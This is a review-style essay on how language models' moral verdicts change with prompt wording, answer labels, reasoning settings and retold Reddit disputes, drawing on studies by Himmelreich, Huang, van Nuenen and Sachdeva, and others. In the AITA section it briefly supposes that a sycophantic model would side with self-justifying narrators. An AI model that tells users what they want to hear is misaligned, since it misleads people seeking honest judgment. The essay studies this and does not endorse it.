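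It is better to report refusals separately, as both studies did in their tables, but researchers must still decide what counts as a refusal. In the replication, 299 of GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies opened with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't" and then discussed the dilemma. Himmelreich counted them as evasions, to match the first study. If a researcher then drops refusals and keeps evasions, GPT-4o's share of yes answers is 35%. Counting the 299 replies as refusals, and so dropping them too, raises the share to 54% without changing the number of yes answers.

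### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Himmelreich's neutral rewording changes the question's meaning, although he describes his rewordings as semantically equivalent. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, point out that an act can be permissible without being required. Someone who thinks you may pull the lever but don't have to could reasonably say yes to "Is it permissible?" and hesitate over "Should I?"

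People distinguish between what is morally acceptable and what is morally required. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) asked 100 Americans one of two randomly assigned questions about the trolley problem. In one group, 70% said diverting the trolley was "morally acceptable", while only 36% of the other group said it was "morally required". The word "should" probably falls somewhere between the two.

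Other evidence on how wording affects people's moral judgments is less consistent. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found only small differences when they swapped "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" and "blameworthy", but they did not test "should". Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) tested it in *It's not right but it's permitted*. Their 660 participants judged the utilitarian option more harshly when asked whether someone should choose it than when asked whether it was impermissible or wrong. The paper also cites a trolley experiment in which more people said that someone should divert the trolley than said that it was permissible to do so.

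At least part of the change under the neutral prompt could therefore be a legitimate response to a different question. This matters most for GPT-4o-mini on the footbridge case, where yes answers rise from 7% to 92%. The view that you may push the man but shouldn't is unusual, but not contradictory.

The objection doesn't apply to the reversed and described prompts, because both keep the question "Should I?" Reversing the order left GPT-4o's 14% on the trolley problem unchanged, so the case against the first study rests mainly on the described prompt. That prompt is sufficient evidence because it raised GPT-4o from 14% to 100% on the trolley problem, and o3-mini from 2% to 71% on the footbridge, without changing the moral question. The description does add facts, such as the certainty that the man's body will stop the trolley, but these are part of the dilemma, and the original prompt relied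 on the model already knowing them.

### What survives of the original claim

Rewording the trolley problem changes LLM verdicts very little. Under the prompts described, GPT-4o always chose to pull the lever and never to push the man. Himmelreich calls its trolley answers utilitarian, but a conventional deontologist would give the same two answers. Pulling the lever is not good evidence of utilitarianism, since most people, and many deontologists, accept diverting the trolley.

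The footbridge case offers better support. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini recommended pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while the other two models never did. This large difference depends on the prompt. Under the original wording, all four models recommended pushing in between 0% and 7% of replies. When asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini approved of it far more often than either reasoning model.

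Himmelreich suggests that reasoning makes answers to the trolley problem more robust instead of more utilitarian. Across the four main prompts, the reasoning models favored pulling the lever 86% to 100% of the time. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, did so 88% to 100% of the time, so the contrast with non-reasoning models depends on GPT-4o alone. As a further control, Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", so that yes meant "don't pull". GPT-4o-mini still said yes 91% of the time, while the two reasoning models never did. GPT-4o-mini's answers are thus weak evidence against the original claim as well, because its 99% yes rate may reflect a tendency to say yes more than a judgment about the lever.

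Comparing GPT-4o with o3 also cannot isolate reasoning, because the two models differ in many other ways. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, dealt with this by switching reasoning on and off within the same model. He put 100 moral scenarios to five newer models, three times in each mode, and compared the majority verdicts:

| Model | Verdicts that changed with reasoning | Average reasoning per reply, in tokens |
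|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 2,639 |

The changes in verdicts are small, and some may be noise, since verdicts differed among three identical requests in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. Madur also had the models name the ethical theory behind each answer. DeepSeek's utilitarian share rose from 43% to 48%, GPT-5.5 named both utilitarian and deontological theories slightly more often, and the other three models barely changed. None of these shifts was statistically significant. Refusals were rare, with only 37 of 3,000 requests failing to produce a usable reply.

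Madur's test is fairer than a comparison between different models, but it varied the amount of reasoning only a little. Claude's 33 tokens are only a couple of sentences, and Gemini's reasoning could be turned down but not off. More reasoning might have had a larger effect. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* reports that reasoning shifts moral choices toward "consequentialist or rule-based" ones, but following rules is closer to deontology than to utilitarianism.

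Madur's scenarios included the footbridge case. With reasoning off or at its minimum, four of the five models answered that pushing the man was not permissible. The fifth, Gemini 3 Flash, approved of pushing him at its lowest reasoning setting.

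## Separating the judgment from the answer word in yes-or-no questions

In Himmelreich's last control, GPT-4o-mini usually said yes both to pulling the lever and to not pulling it. Other models tend to say no to both versions of a question, which gives the user no usable advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a case in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The two questions are whether you leave the call to help and whether you stay on the call instead of helping.

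### Models that say no both ways

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first of the paper's four studies used 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought. A representative US sample of 285 people answered the same questions.

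The models differed from people in two ways that are easy to confuse. They had a strong *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing. They chose to help others about half the time when helping required a change of course, much as people did, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. They also had a *yes-no bias*, a tendency to answer "no" whatever that answer meant. Reversing the question distinguishes the two. If the choice is whether to leave a call, a model with only the omission bias will say no to leaving and yes to staying, while a model with the yes-no bias may say no to both.

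In the second study, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and recruited 474 new participants, and the models showed both biases again. The third study used everyday situations modeled on Reddit's AITA posts, with questions about both acting and not acting. People's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the "yes" and "no" versions, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

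The final study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find where the biases came from. The version that Meta had trained to behave as a chatbot had both biases. The version without that training had neither, and neither did Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Further training therefore does not by itself produce the biases, but something in the chatbot training probably does, at least in this family of models.

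### Asking for approval and opposition

A model's lean toward "no" has at least three possible causes. The model may favor the word "no". It may favor whichever answer comes last, since prompts usually say "yes or no". Or it may tend to reject whatever the question proposes, in which case the lean is part of its judgment. Ordinary yes-or-no questions can't distinguish between these causes.

In *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, Huang (2026) separated the judgment from the answer word by varying each independently. The study used 20 dilemmas, 19 of them word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials, on subjects such as assisted suicide, a ransom demand and the killing of a tyrant. It covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, most of which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The experiment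 took 1,353,104 separate requests at temperature 1. Several Claude configurations refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

The basic comparison changes one word. After the story, the prompt asks either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE" the proposed act, and requests a yes or a no. Call *p₊* the probability that the model supports the act under the first question, which means saying yes. Call *p₋* the probability that it supports the act under the second, which means saying no. Huang combines them in two ways:

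z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The *stance*, z, runs from −1 (always against the act) to +1 (always for it). The *bias*, b, is zero if reversing the question makes no difference, and negative if the model leans toward "no".

Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time to "Do you approve?" and also 30% of the time to "Do you oppose?" Because a "no" to the second question counts as support, the model supports the act in 30% of replies to the first question and 70% of replies to the second. Its leaning for or against the act is z = 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, and its leaning toward "yes" or "no" is b = 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is a considerable leaning toward "no". A researcher who asked only "Do you approve?" would have reported 70% disapproval.

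These formulas can also reverse a conclusion drawn from older data. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. A neutral version offered two descriptions to choose from, while others asked "Do you agree?" or "Do you disagree?" that the first description was right. Braun concluded that the models lean toward "no" in English, whether "no" means agreement or disagreement, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

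But for the "disagree" question, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model had chosen the *second* description in the neutral version. A "no" there means the first description, so the baseline is the wrong one. Calculating b from Braun's counts for 3,394 English questions gives a different result:

| Model | First description, neutral | "Yes" to "agree?" | "No" to "disagree?" | b |
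|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | −0.02 |

Across these two questions, four of the models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. But all five chose the first description less often in both questions than in the neutral version. The format changed which description they favored, and a preference for the word "no" cannot explain that change.

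### Splitting the bias into word and position

Huang asked each question with "yes or no" and again with "no or yes". If the model favors the word "no", b will be negative in both orders. If it favors the last option, b will be negative when "no" comes last and positive when "yes" does. The average of the two values therefore measures the preference for a word, and half their difference measures the preference for a position. These two measures add up to the bias under the usual order.

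Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest bias of the 23 configurations, at −0.91. A consistent model says yes to exactly one of the two questions, so half its answers are yes. A bias of −0.91 means Sonnet said yes less than 5% of the time. The word accounts for −0.70 of the bias and the position for −0.21, so the bias would still have been about −0.48 with "no" printed first.

These are the results for the eight models that Huang tested with reasoning off, with a last column that comes from prompts using the letters A and B:

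| Model | Bias, "yes or no" | Word | Position | Pull toward affirming, A/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
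| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Large biases toward "no" appear only in Claude models, though not in Sonnet 5. The two Gemini models, which Huang tested only with reasoning on, also had biases close to zero.

Sonnet 4.5's split is less certain than the others because many of its replies were unusable. With "no" printed first, it failed to give a readable yes or no to 44% of the "oppose" prompts and 26% of the "approve" prompts. With "yes" first, it failed on 2% and 4%, respectively. Huang calculated the split only from complete sets of matched replies, which made up 43% of the planned sets.

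### Letters in place of yes and no

The "word" figure still combines a preference for the word "no" with a tendency to reject. To separate them, Huang told the models to answer with a letter. A meant yes and B meant no in half the prompts, and the reverse in the other half. With the two verbs and the two printed orders, this makes eight prompts per dilemma. The last column of the table gives the average over all eight, which shows whether the model tends to affirm or reject regardless of the letter.

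For Sonnet 4.5, that tendency was close to zero. Its frequent "no" answers therefore seem to come from the word itself rather than the judgment, although only 11 dilemmas produced enough usable replies for this test. With letters as answers, Sonnet chose B more often whatever it stood for, with a bias of 0.40. Llama 2 showed a similar bias in the self-driving-car dilemmas when Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)".

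For other pairs of labels, Sonnet 4.5's pull toward the second label was 0.23 with the numbers 1 and 2, 0.60 with "I do" and "I do not", and 0.71 with the Chinese words for yes and no. Labels that resembled a real "no" generally had a stronger pull on the Claude models than arbitrary ones, with some exceptions.

Luna's results were the reverse of Sonnet's. With the words yes and no, Luna seemed consistent, with a bias of only −0.08. With letters, it leaned strongly toward affirming (+0.42), choosing the letter that meant yes 71% of the time, whereas a consistent model would do so 50% of the time. Numbers (+0.38) and plus and minus signs (+0.39) gave similar results, so a test that used only yes and no would have missed Luna's bias toward affirming.

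Luna's results also complicate the explanation in the paper's title. In an earlier round with seven configurations, Huang found almost no pull toward affirming or rejecting in any of the commercial models, and concluded that the bias lay in the printed answers. That round did not include Luna, GPT-5.4 mini or Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's pull depended on the labels (+0.25 with numbers, −0.10 with plus and minus signs), whereas Luna's was about the same with all three arbitrary label pairs.

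### A different way to reverse the question

Even Luna's result depends on how Huang reversed the question. "Approve" and "oppose" are not exact opposites, since someone with no opinion can truthfully say no to both. Huang therefore repeated the experiment on three configurations with a reversal closer to Cheung and colleagues' method. Each pair of questions named two opposed courses of action, such as leaving the call and staying on it.

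Under this version, Luna's pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with letters, from +0.38 to +0.07 with numbers, and from +0.39 to +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and all three 95% intervals included zero. These drops were far larger than any change Huang saw in Luna's averages when repeating identical prompts days later. So Luna does tend to affirm with "approve" and "oppose", but there is no good evidence that this tendency extends to other yes-or-no questions.

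Meanwhile, Luna developed a lean toward "no" when the labels were words, with its figure falling from −0.03 to −0.29. The gap between its results with words and with letters hardly changed (0.45 before and 0.42 after). This would be consistent with the English word "no" lowering Luna's figure by a constant amount, which had previously hidden its tendency to affirm. However, the results with other labels do not fit this explanation, since Luna was almost indifferent between the Chinese words for yes and no and preferred "I do" to "I do not".

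The new questions strengthened the original bias in both Claude models in the repeat experiment, from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that the models weren't merely being neutral, because neutrality is a poor reason to reject both of two opposed courses of action.

Huang responds to the neutrality objection partly by noting that 97.5% of free-text answers committed to a course of action, but this is weak evidence because those prompts told the model "You must decide". The better argument is that the pull toward rejection disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no". A neutral model should have rejected both questions in letters too.

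Wording also matters within the Claude family. In the earlier round, Huang asked Sonnet 4.6 the original closing questions from Cheung and colleagues. The bias was only −0.12, and averaging over the two answer orders reduced it to +0.01 (interval −0.12 to +0.16). For that model and those questions, answer order could account for the whole bias.

### Measuring a stance on a scale

If yes-or-no answers are this unreliable, is there a stable judgment behind them? Huang checked by asking the models to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The 24 versions of the rating question differed in four ways:

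- the scale ran from 0 to 10 or from 0 to 100;
- the high end meant acceptable or unacceptable;
- the question asked whether the act was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether someone should do it;
- the model rated either the proposed act or its alternative.

Huang converted each rating to a number between 0 and 1, subtracted the alternative's rating from the act's, and averaged the results. A model that rates the act 7 out of 10 and the alternative 3 out of 10 gets a stance of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The stance, θ (theta), runs from −1, for the option that follows a moral rule, to +1, for the option with the better balance of costs and benefits.

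Across wordings of the rating question, θ had a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the same configurations, the most and least acceptable acts were 1.35 to 1.98 apart, so the ratings clearly distinguish acts that a model accepts from acts it rejects. They are less informative about close cases. On the "Ladder" dilemma, Sonnet 4.6 had a stance of +0.04 with a spread of 0.15, so the form of the question could determine which side it favored.

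In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between forms came from the wording and 10% from randomness. Repeating one prompt many times would have missed most of this variation. Switching between "acceptable", "right" and "should" had the largest effect. Some of that effect may be legitimate, for the reason Kahane and Shackel gave about "permissible" and "should".

The scale also showed a disagreement between models that answer words do not explain. On a dilemma called "Rwanda", Gemini 3 Flash gave the cost-benefit option +0.99, while the other leading models averaged −0.67. Huang read a sample of Gemini's replies and found that the reasoning before the rating supported that option. Gemini also chose it when answering in its own words.

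### Why the bias is largest in undecided cases

The graded stance also helps to explain why a bias can be large on one dilemma and invisible on another. Huang modeled the yes-or-no answers with a logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability:

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

Here *m* is the model's *susceptibility*, or how much the format shifts its stance before it answers. A negative *m* means a shift toward "no". The other quantity, *s*, measures how gradually the answers change from "no" to "yes" as the stance rises. Huang calls it *decisiveness*, but a smaller *s* means a more decisive model.

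Take m = −0.2 and s = 0.2, which is close to what Huang estimated for the pull of the word "no" on Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off. The susceptibility is the same in every row below:

| Stance θ | "Yes" to "approve?" | "No" to "oppose?" | Bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 27% | 73% | −0.46 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 95% | −0.22 |
| 0.8 (strongly in favor) | 95% | 99% | −0.04 |

At θ = 0, reversing the question raises the model's support for the act from 27% to 73%. At θ = 0.8, reversing it barely changes the result, because the model already supports the act almost always. This model would therefore look much more stable on a benchmark of clear cases than on one of hard cases.

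Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. By Huang's count, Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only 3 of the 18 dilemmas, so its small bias is weak evidence that the format doesn't affect it. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning off is better evidence that a model can resist the format, because it was close to undecided on 17 dilemmas, about as many as Sonnet 4.5, but had hardly any bias. The interval for its susceptibility to the word ran from −0.12 to +0.09, so a modest effect is still possible.

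The quantity s resembles the sampling temperature, but s describes how the model's probabilities depend on its stance, while temperature acts only on probabilities already computed. Huang could measure both in two small open models. The effective temperatures were 1.00 and 0.90, close to the setting of 1, but s was about 0.3 in each model. When Huang switched reasoning on, s fell by roughly half.

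To test the logistic model, Huang used it to predict how Claude Haiku 4.5 would answer ten new dilemmas, and fixed the predictions before processing any of the yes-or-no replies. The predicted averages were −0.44 for the word pull and −0.37 for the position pull, close to the actual −0.49 and −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position. For position, assuming the same average as on the old dilemmas would have worked better. The formulas explain well why undecided cases are vulnerable, but they cannot yet reliably predict how much a particular verdict will move.

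### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced the bias sharply in some models and did little in others. This table compares reasoning off with the highest setting that Huang tested for each model. It gives the median amount of reasoning at that setting in tokens (words or word fragments), and the change in the graded stance:

| Model | Bias, reasoning off | Bias, highest setting | Reasoning tokens | Change in θ |
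|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.22 | 476 | −0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.42 | 639 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.04 | 191 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 | −0.18 | 656 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.01 | −0.04 | 161 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.11 | 229 | +0.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.09 | 65 | +0.19 |

Reasoning removed nearly all of Opus 5's bias in fewer than 200 tokens, while Haiku still had more than half of its bias after over 600. GPT-5.4 mini had no bias without reasoning but developed one toward "yes" with it, and this bias was larger at the low reasoning setting (+0.19) than at the high one. Luna's tendency to affirm when answering in letters weakened with reasoning, from +0.42 to +0.23.

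The last column helps test the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In all three OpenAI models, θ rose toward the cost-benefit option, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The Claude models showed no such shift. Each model is compared with itself, as in Madur's test, and the scale doesn't use the words yes or no. These results support the claim better than Pfeffer and colleagues' own experiment did, but only for OpenAI's models, and the effect is much smaller. A rise of 0.19 covers about a tenth of the scale.

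Turning reasoning on does not guarantee that the model reasons. Sonnet 4.6 with an allowance of 8,000 reasoning tokens used a median of seven. At low effort it skipped reasoning in 96.5% of requests, and its bias was −0.29, about the same as with reasoning off. A researcher who recorded only the setting could easily conclude that reasoning has no effect on the bias.

At the highest setting, Huang's software could not read 2,400 of Sonnet 4.6's 6,912 yes-or-no replies. In all but one of these, this was because the model had put its answer in bold type with a full stop inside the markers. A more lenient reading rule changed the estimated bias from −0.18 to −0.13.

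### Letting the model answer in its own words

Letting the model choose directly between two courses of action avoids answer words. In the earlier round, this kept the bias below 0.1 in every model. Huang also removed the options by asking the model what it would do and telling it to name a single course of action in its own words, without a yes, a no or a letter. This request had 12 versions, and 21 of the 23 configurations produced 23,035 answers.

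Huang then used two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, to turn the answers into verdicts. The judges recorded which of the two courses an answer chose, or that it chose neither. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. In all 159 disagreements, one judge recorded a choice and the other recorded neither.

Huang also tested the judge models for format biases. Reversing the order of the options changed none of 2,257 judgments, and replacing the judges' labels with neutral ones changed none of 1,123. The resulting verdicts also matched the graded ratings well. When Huang correlated the two across the dilemmas for each configuration, the median correlation was 0.87.

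Part of this success comes from the task, because deciding which of two named actions a reply recommends is much easier than sorting a reply about a Reddit quarrel into five kinds of blame. High agreement between judges means only that turning the replies into verdicts added little error. The model might still choose a different action if asked again.

The judges were less reliable on hedged answers. Huang read 120 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones, without seeing the judges' decisions. When Huang and a judge both classified an answer as containing a choice, they almost always agreed on which one. Huang agreed with the Anthropic judge 88% of the time, and with the OpenAI judge 78% of the time, on whether an answer contained a choice.

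## Retelling the same Reddit dispute

The experiments on trolleys, self-driving cars and yes-or-no questions mostly changed the instructions around a dilemma. Someone who asks a chatbot about a real quarrel also chooses how to describe it. They may mention the weather, leave out their age, apologize for themselves or complain that the other person always behaves like this. If these choices affect the verdict, two people with the same quarrel can get different advice.

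The choice of model greatly affects the verdict, even when the wording of a post stays the same. In 2025, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested seven models on unedited Reddit posts. Each model was moderately to highly consistent across repeated runs, but the models agreed poorly with one another. Their combined verdicts still came close to the Reddit consensus. In March 2026, the researchers published a follow-up in which they edited the posts.

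### Eleven versions of each post

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had a separate language model write 11 edited versions of each. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged every version, which gave about 129,000 verdicts to compare with those on the originals. There were three families of edit:

- **Surface edits** (three versions) add, remove or change a minor detail. One inserted the sentence "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season."
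- **Persuasion cues** (six versions) change how the narrator presents the case. Three are meant to count against the narrator, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and three are meant to help.
- **Changes of narrator** (two versions) rewrite the whole post. One keeps the first person but removes every trace of Reddit. The other uses the third person, so that an ex who gave "me" a gaming chair becomes a partner who gave one to "the main person".

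The two reviewers who checked 100 of the edits agreed that the central conflict had survived in all of them, but their answers about accidental changes matched on only 75. One reviewer flagged 19 edits and the other flagged 8, with only one in common. The audit therefore gives little idea of how often the rewriting model changed something it should have left alone.

These are the flip rates, with each model's noise floor for comparison:

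| Model | Noise floor, two runs | Surface edits | Persuasion cues | Change of narrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.1% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.9% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 5.5% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

These noise floors are about two-thirds of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's three-run figures, which average 8.3%, because each flip rate compares only two verdicts.

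Across all 11 edits, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. Replacing the model had a larger effect than any of the edits, since pairs of these models agreed on an average of only 71% of the original posts.

A flip from NTA to YTA matters more to the person asking than one from NTA to NAH, because only the first changes whether the narrator is to blame. Overall, 58% of flips did so. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen, which rarely used the intermediate verdicts.

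### Details that should not matter

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as noise because 7.5% is below their average floor of 8.3%. That is reasonable for DeepSeek, which changes its verdict about as often when the post stays the same, but wrong for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% is well above even its published floor of 3.9%. Averaging the floors hides this difference because DeepSeek's higher floor offsets GPT-4.1's lower one.

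A few of the surface edits may not have been trivial. In a post about body image, the rewriting model deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight. At least three of the four models then changed their verdicts, as a careful human judge might have.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues added much more irrelevant material. They took short personal stories that human raters had scored as pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral or unpleasant (such as a foul smell), and left out any that were emotionally extreme or had a moral lesson. They put one of these stories in the system message, followed by the usual instructions, and asked GPT-4.1 and three small open models to judge 250 AITA posts. They measured how the average probability of each verdict changed, rather than counting flips.

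Unpleasant stories made ESH more likely. The largest increase was in Google's Gemma 3 4B, at 7.1 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, the increase was only 4.5 points, so more than a third of the effect came from adding any story. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. These averages could hide individual verdicts moving in opposite directions, but they give no sign that an irrelevant anecdote has a large effect on verdicts in Reddit disputes.

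The paper's abstract reports shifts of over 30%, but that figure comes from a different test, which used one-sentence scenarios with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 points on average. Most of that drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that probability. The largest gap between unpleasant and neutral stories in any model was a little over 10 points.

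The stories may also have been more relevant in that test. Shaw and colleagues rewrote them in the second person, so the unpleasant event had just happened to the reader. When they turned on reasoning in Qwen3 4B, one of its reasoning traces included the possibility that a bad experience with a roommate might affect the person's decision. The model seems to have been predicting, at least sometimes, what someone would do instead of choosing what they should do.

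### When the narrator argues a case

In one Reddit post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, the narrator's girlfriend, who often suffers severe anxiety after caffeine, asked for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her into changing her mind, and she felt judged. The narrator ended the post by asking whether questioning her decision made them the asshole. Three of the four models found nobody at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend.

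The rewriting model then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." This was supposed to help the narrator, but three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. Claude's explanation used the word "paternalistic", and Qwen's described the narrator as "judgmental and unsupportive". The change might well have worked on a *sycophantic* model, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear.

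This post is far from typical. Four models each judged 11 edited versions of it, and 26 of the 44 verdicts (59%) flipped. Across the whole study, adding a self-justifying line raised the share of YTA verdicts by only 1.9 percentage points.

The models may also have been right to change their verdicts. The edit added confidence but also removed the narrator's doubt, and someone who pressures a partner and sees nothing wrong with it may deserve more blame than someone who wonders whether they went too far. The rewriting model had instructions to remove statements that contradicted the new line. In another post, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" and added that the narrator felt justified. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models distrust people who defend themselves, but the models could equally have been reacting to the missing remorse.

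Other persuasion cues add evidence more directly. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is information about the narrator's conduct. Friends' disapproval is weaker evidence because they may have heard only one side, but a fair judge could still give it some weight. Unlike a flip after a remark about the weather, a flip after one of these lines doesn't necessarily show that the verdict is unstable.

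Among flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame, most went toward blame, even when the cue was meant to help the narrator. Cues meant to hurt the narrator produced 1,931 flips toward blame and 601 away from it, while cues meant to help produced 1,404 toward blame and 938 away. Both splits are too uneven to be random, so the cues did have an effect, though often the opposite of the intended one.

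*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested self-criticism and self-defense in conversation. It split 100 AITA posts into segments and had one model play the poster, revealing the story to an adviser one segment at a time. The poster was neutral, conceded fault or defended what they had done. Seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, each served as the adviser. For every adviser, the average gap between its final probability of YTA and Reddit's verdict was about the same for all three styles.

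An average error cannot show that style did not affect the verdicts. Samanta and colleagues gave equal weight to the group of posts where Reddit users blamed the poster and the group where they didn't. Suppose that conceding fault raises the probability of YTA by 10 points in every dispute. The error then falls by 10 points in the first group and rises by 10 points in the second, so the average stays the same.

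Similarly, in another of their comparisons, models that chatted with the poster gave a lower probability of YTA than models that simply received the same facts. This increased the error on posts where the poster was at fault and reduced it on the others, while the overall average barely changed for most models.

Style did affect what the advisers wrote during the conversation. When posters conceded fault, the advisers rejected justified self-blame in 6% to 20% of replies, compared with at most 5% for the other two styles. So an admission of guilt can lead to a harsher verdict in a forced choice and to reassurance in a conversation, although the two studies used different models.

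### A new narrator or a new task?

Changing the narrator flipped 24.3% of verdicts, by far the most of any change, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models use the narrator's voice as a clue to who is to blame. But their first-person rewrite kept the same narrator. It turned "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" and removed any other references to Reddit. It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not much less than the 27.3% for the third-person version, which is a problem for their explanation.

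One possible reason is that these edits rewrote the entire post, while a surface edit changed at most one sentence. More rewriting creates more chances for an accidental change, so the low flip rate for surface edits is a poor baseline. A full paraphrase that kept the first person and the forum's style would be a better baseline.

The classification prompt also changed with the story. The models judged the original posts using the AITA labels as the forum defines them, the first-person rewrites using labels such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault", and the third-person rewrites using another set. These labels do not mean quite the same thing. If you trip and break a friend's vase, you are at fault, but few people would call you an asshole. In the 2025 study, Mistral 7B's verdicts depended heavily on how it interpreted "asshole".

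The 24.3% therefore combines a new voice, a new style and a new set of labels. Judging the original posts with the neutral labels would show how much the labels contribute. (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did test other changes to the instructions, which had effects of a similar size or larger.)

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested a change of narrator in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. They took 200 posts in which Reddit's top comment blamed the poster, and had a model retell each one in the third person, calling the poster "Person A". The tested models replied to both versions in their own words, without set labels. A judge model then compared the two replies. Each pair scored 1 if the reply to the first-person version put less blame on the poster, 0 if the reply to the third-person version did, and ½ if both reached the same conclusion.

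An average of 0.5 means that neither the first-person nor the third-person version got softer replies overall. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were not generally more lenient toward people telling their own story. Llama 4 Scout, an older open model, scored 0.56, which means its first-person reply was the softer one 12 percentage points more often than its third-person reply.

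Like Gemma's steady verdict totals, a score of 0.5 can hide many individual changes. It could mean that no verdicts changed or that 30% moved in each direction. The confidence interval gives a rough idea of which is closer, because it widens as more verdicts change. With 200 posts and a standard interval, Claude's range of 0.45 to 0.50 implies that verdicts differed, in one direction or the other, on roughly 10% to 20% of posts. Some of these differences must be noise, since the models would not always give the same judgment twice.

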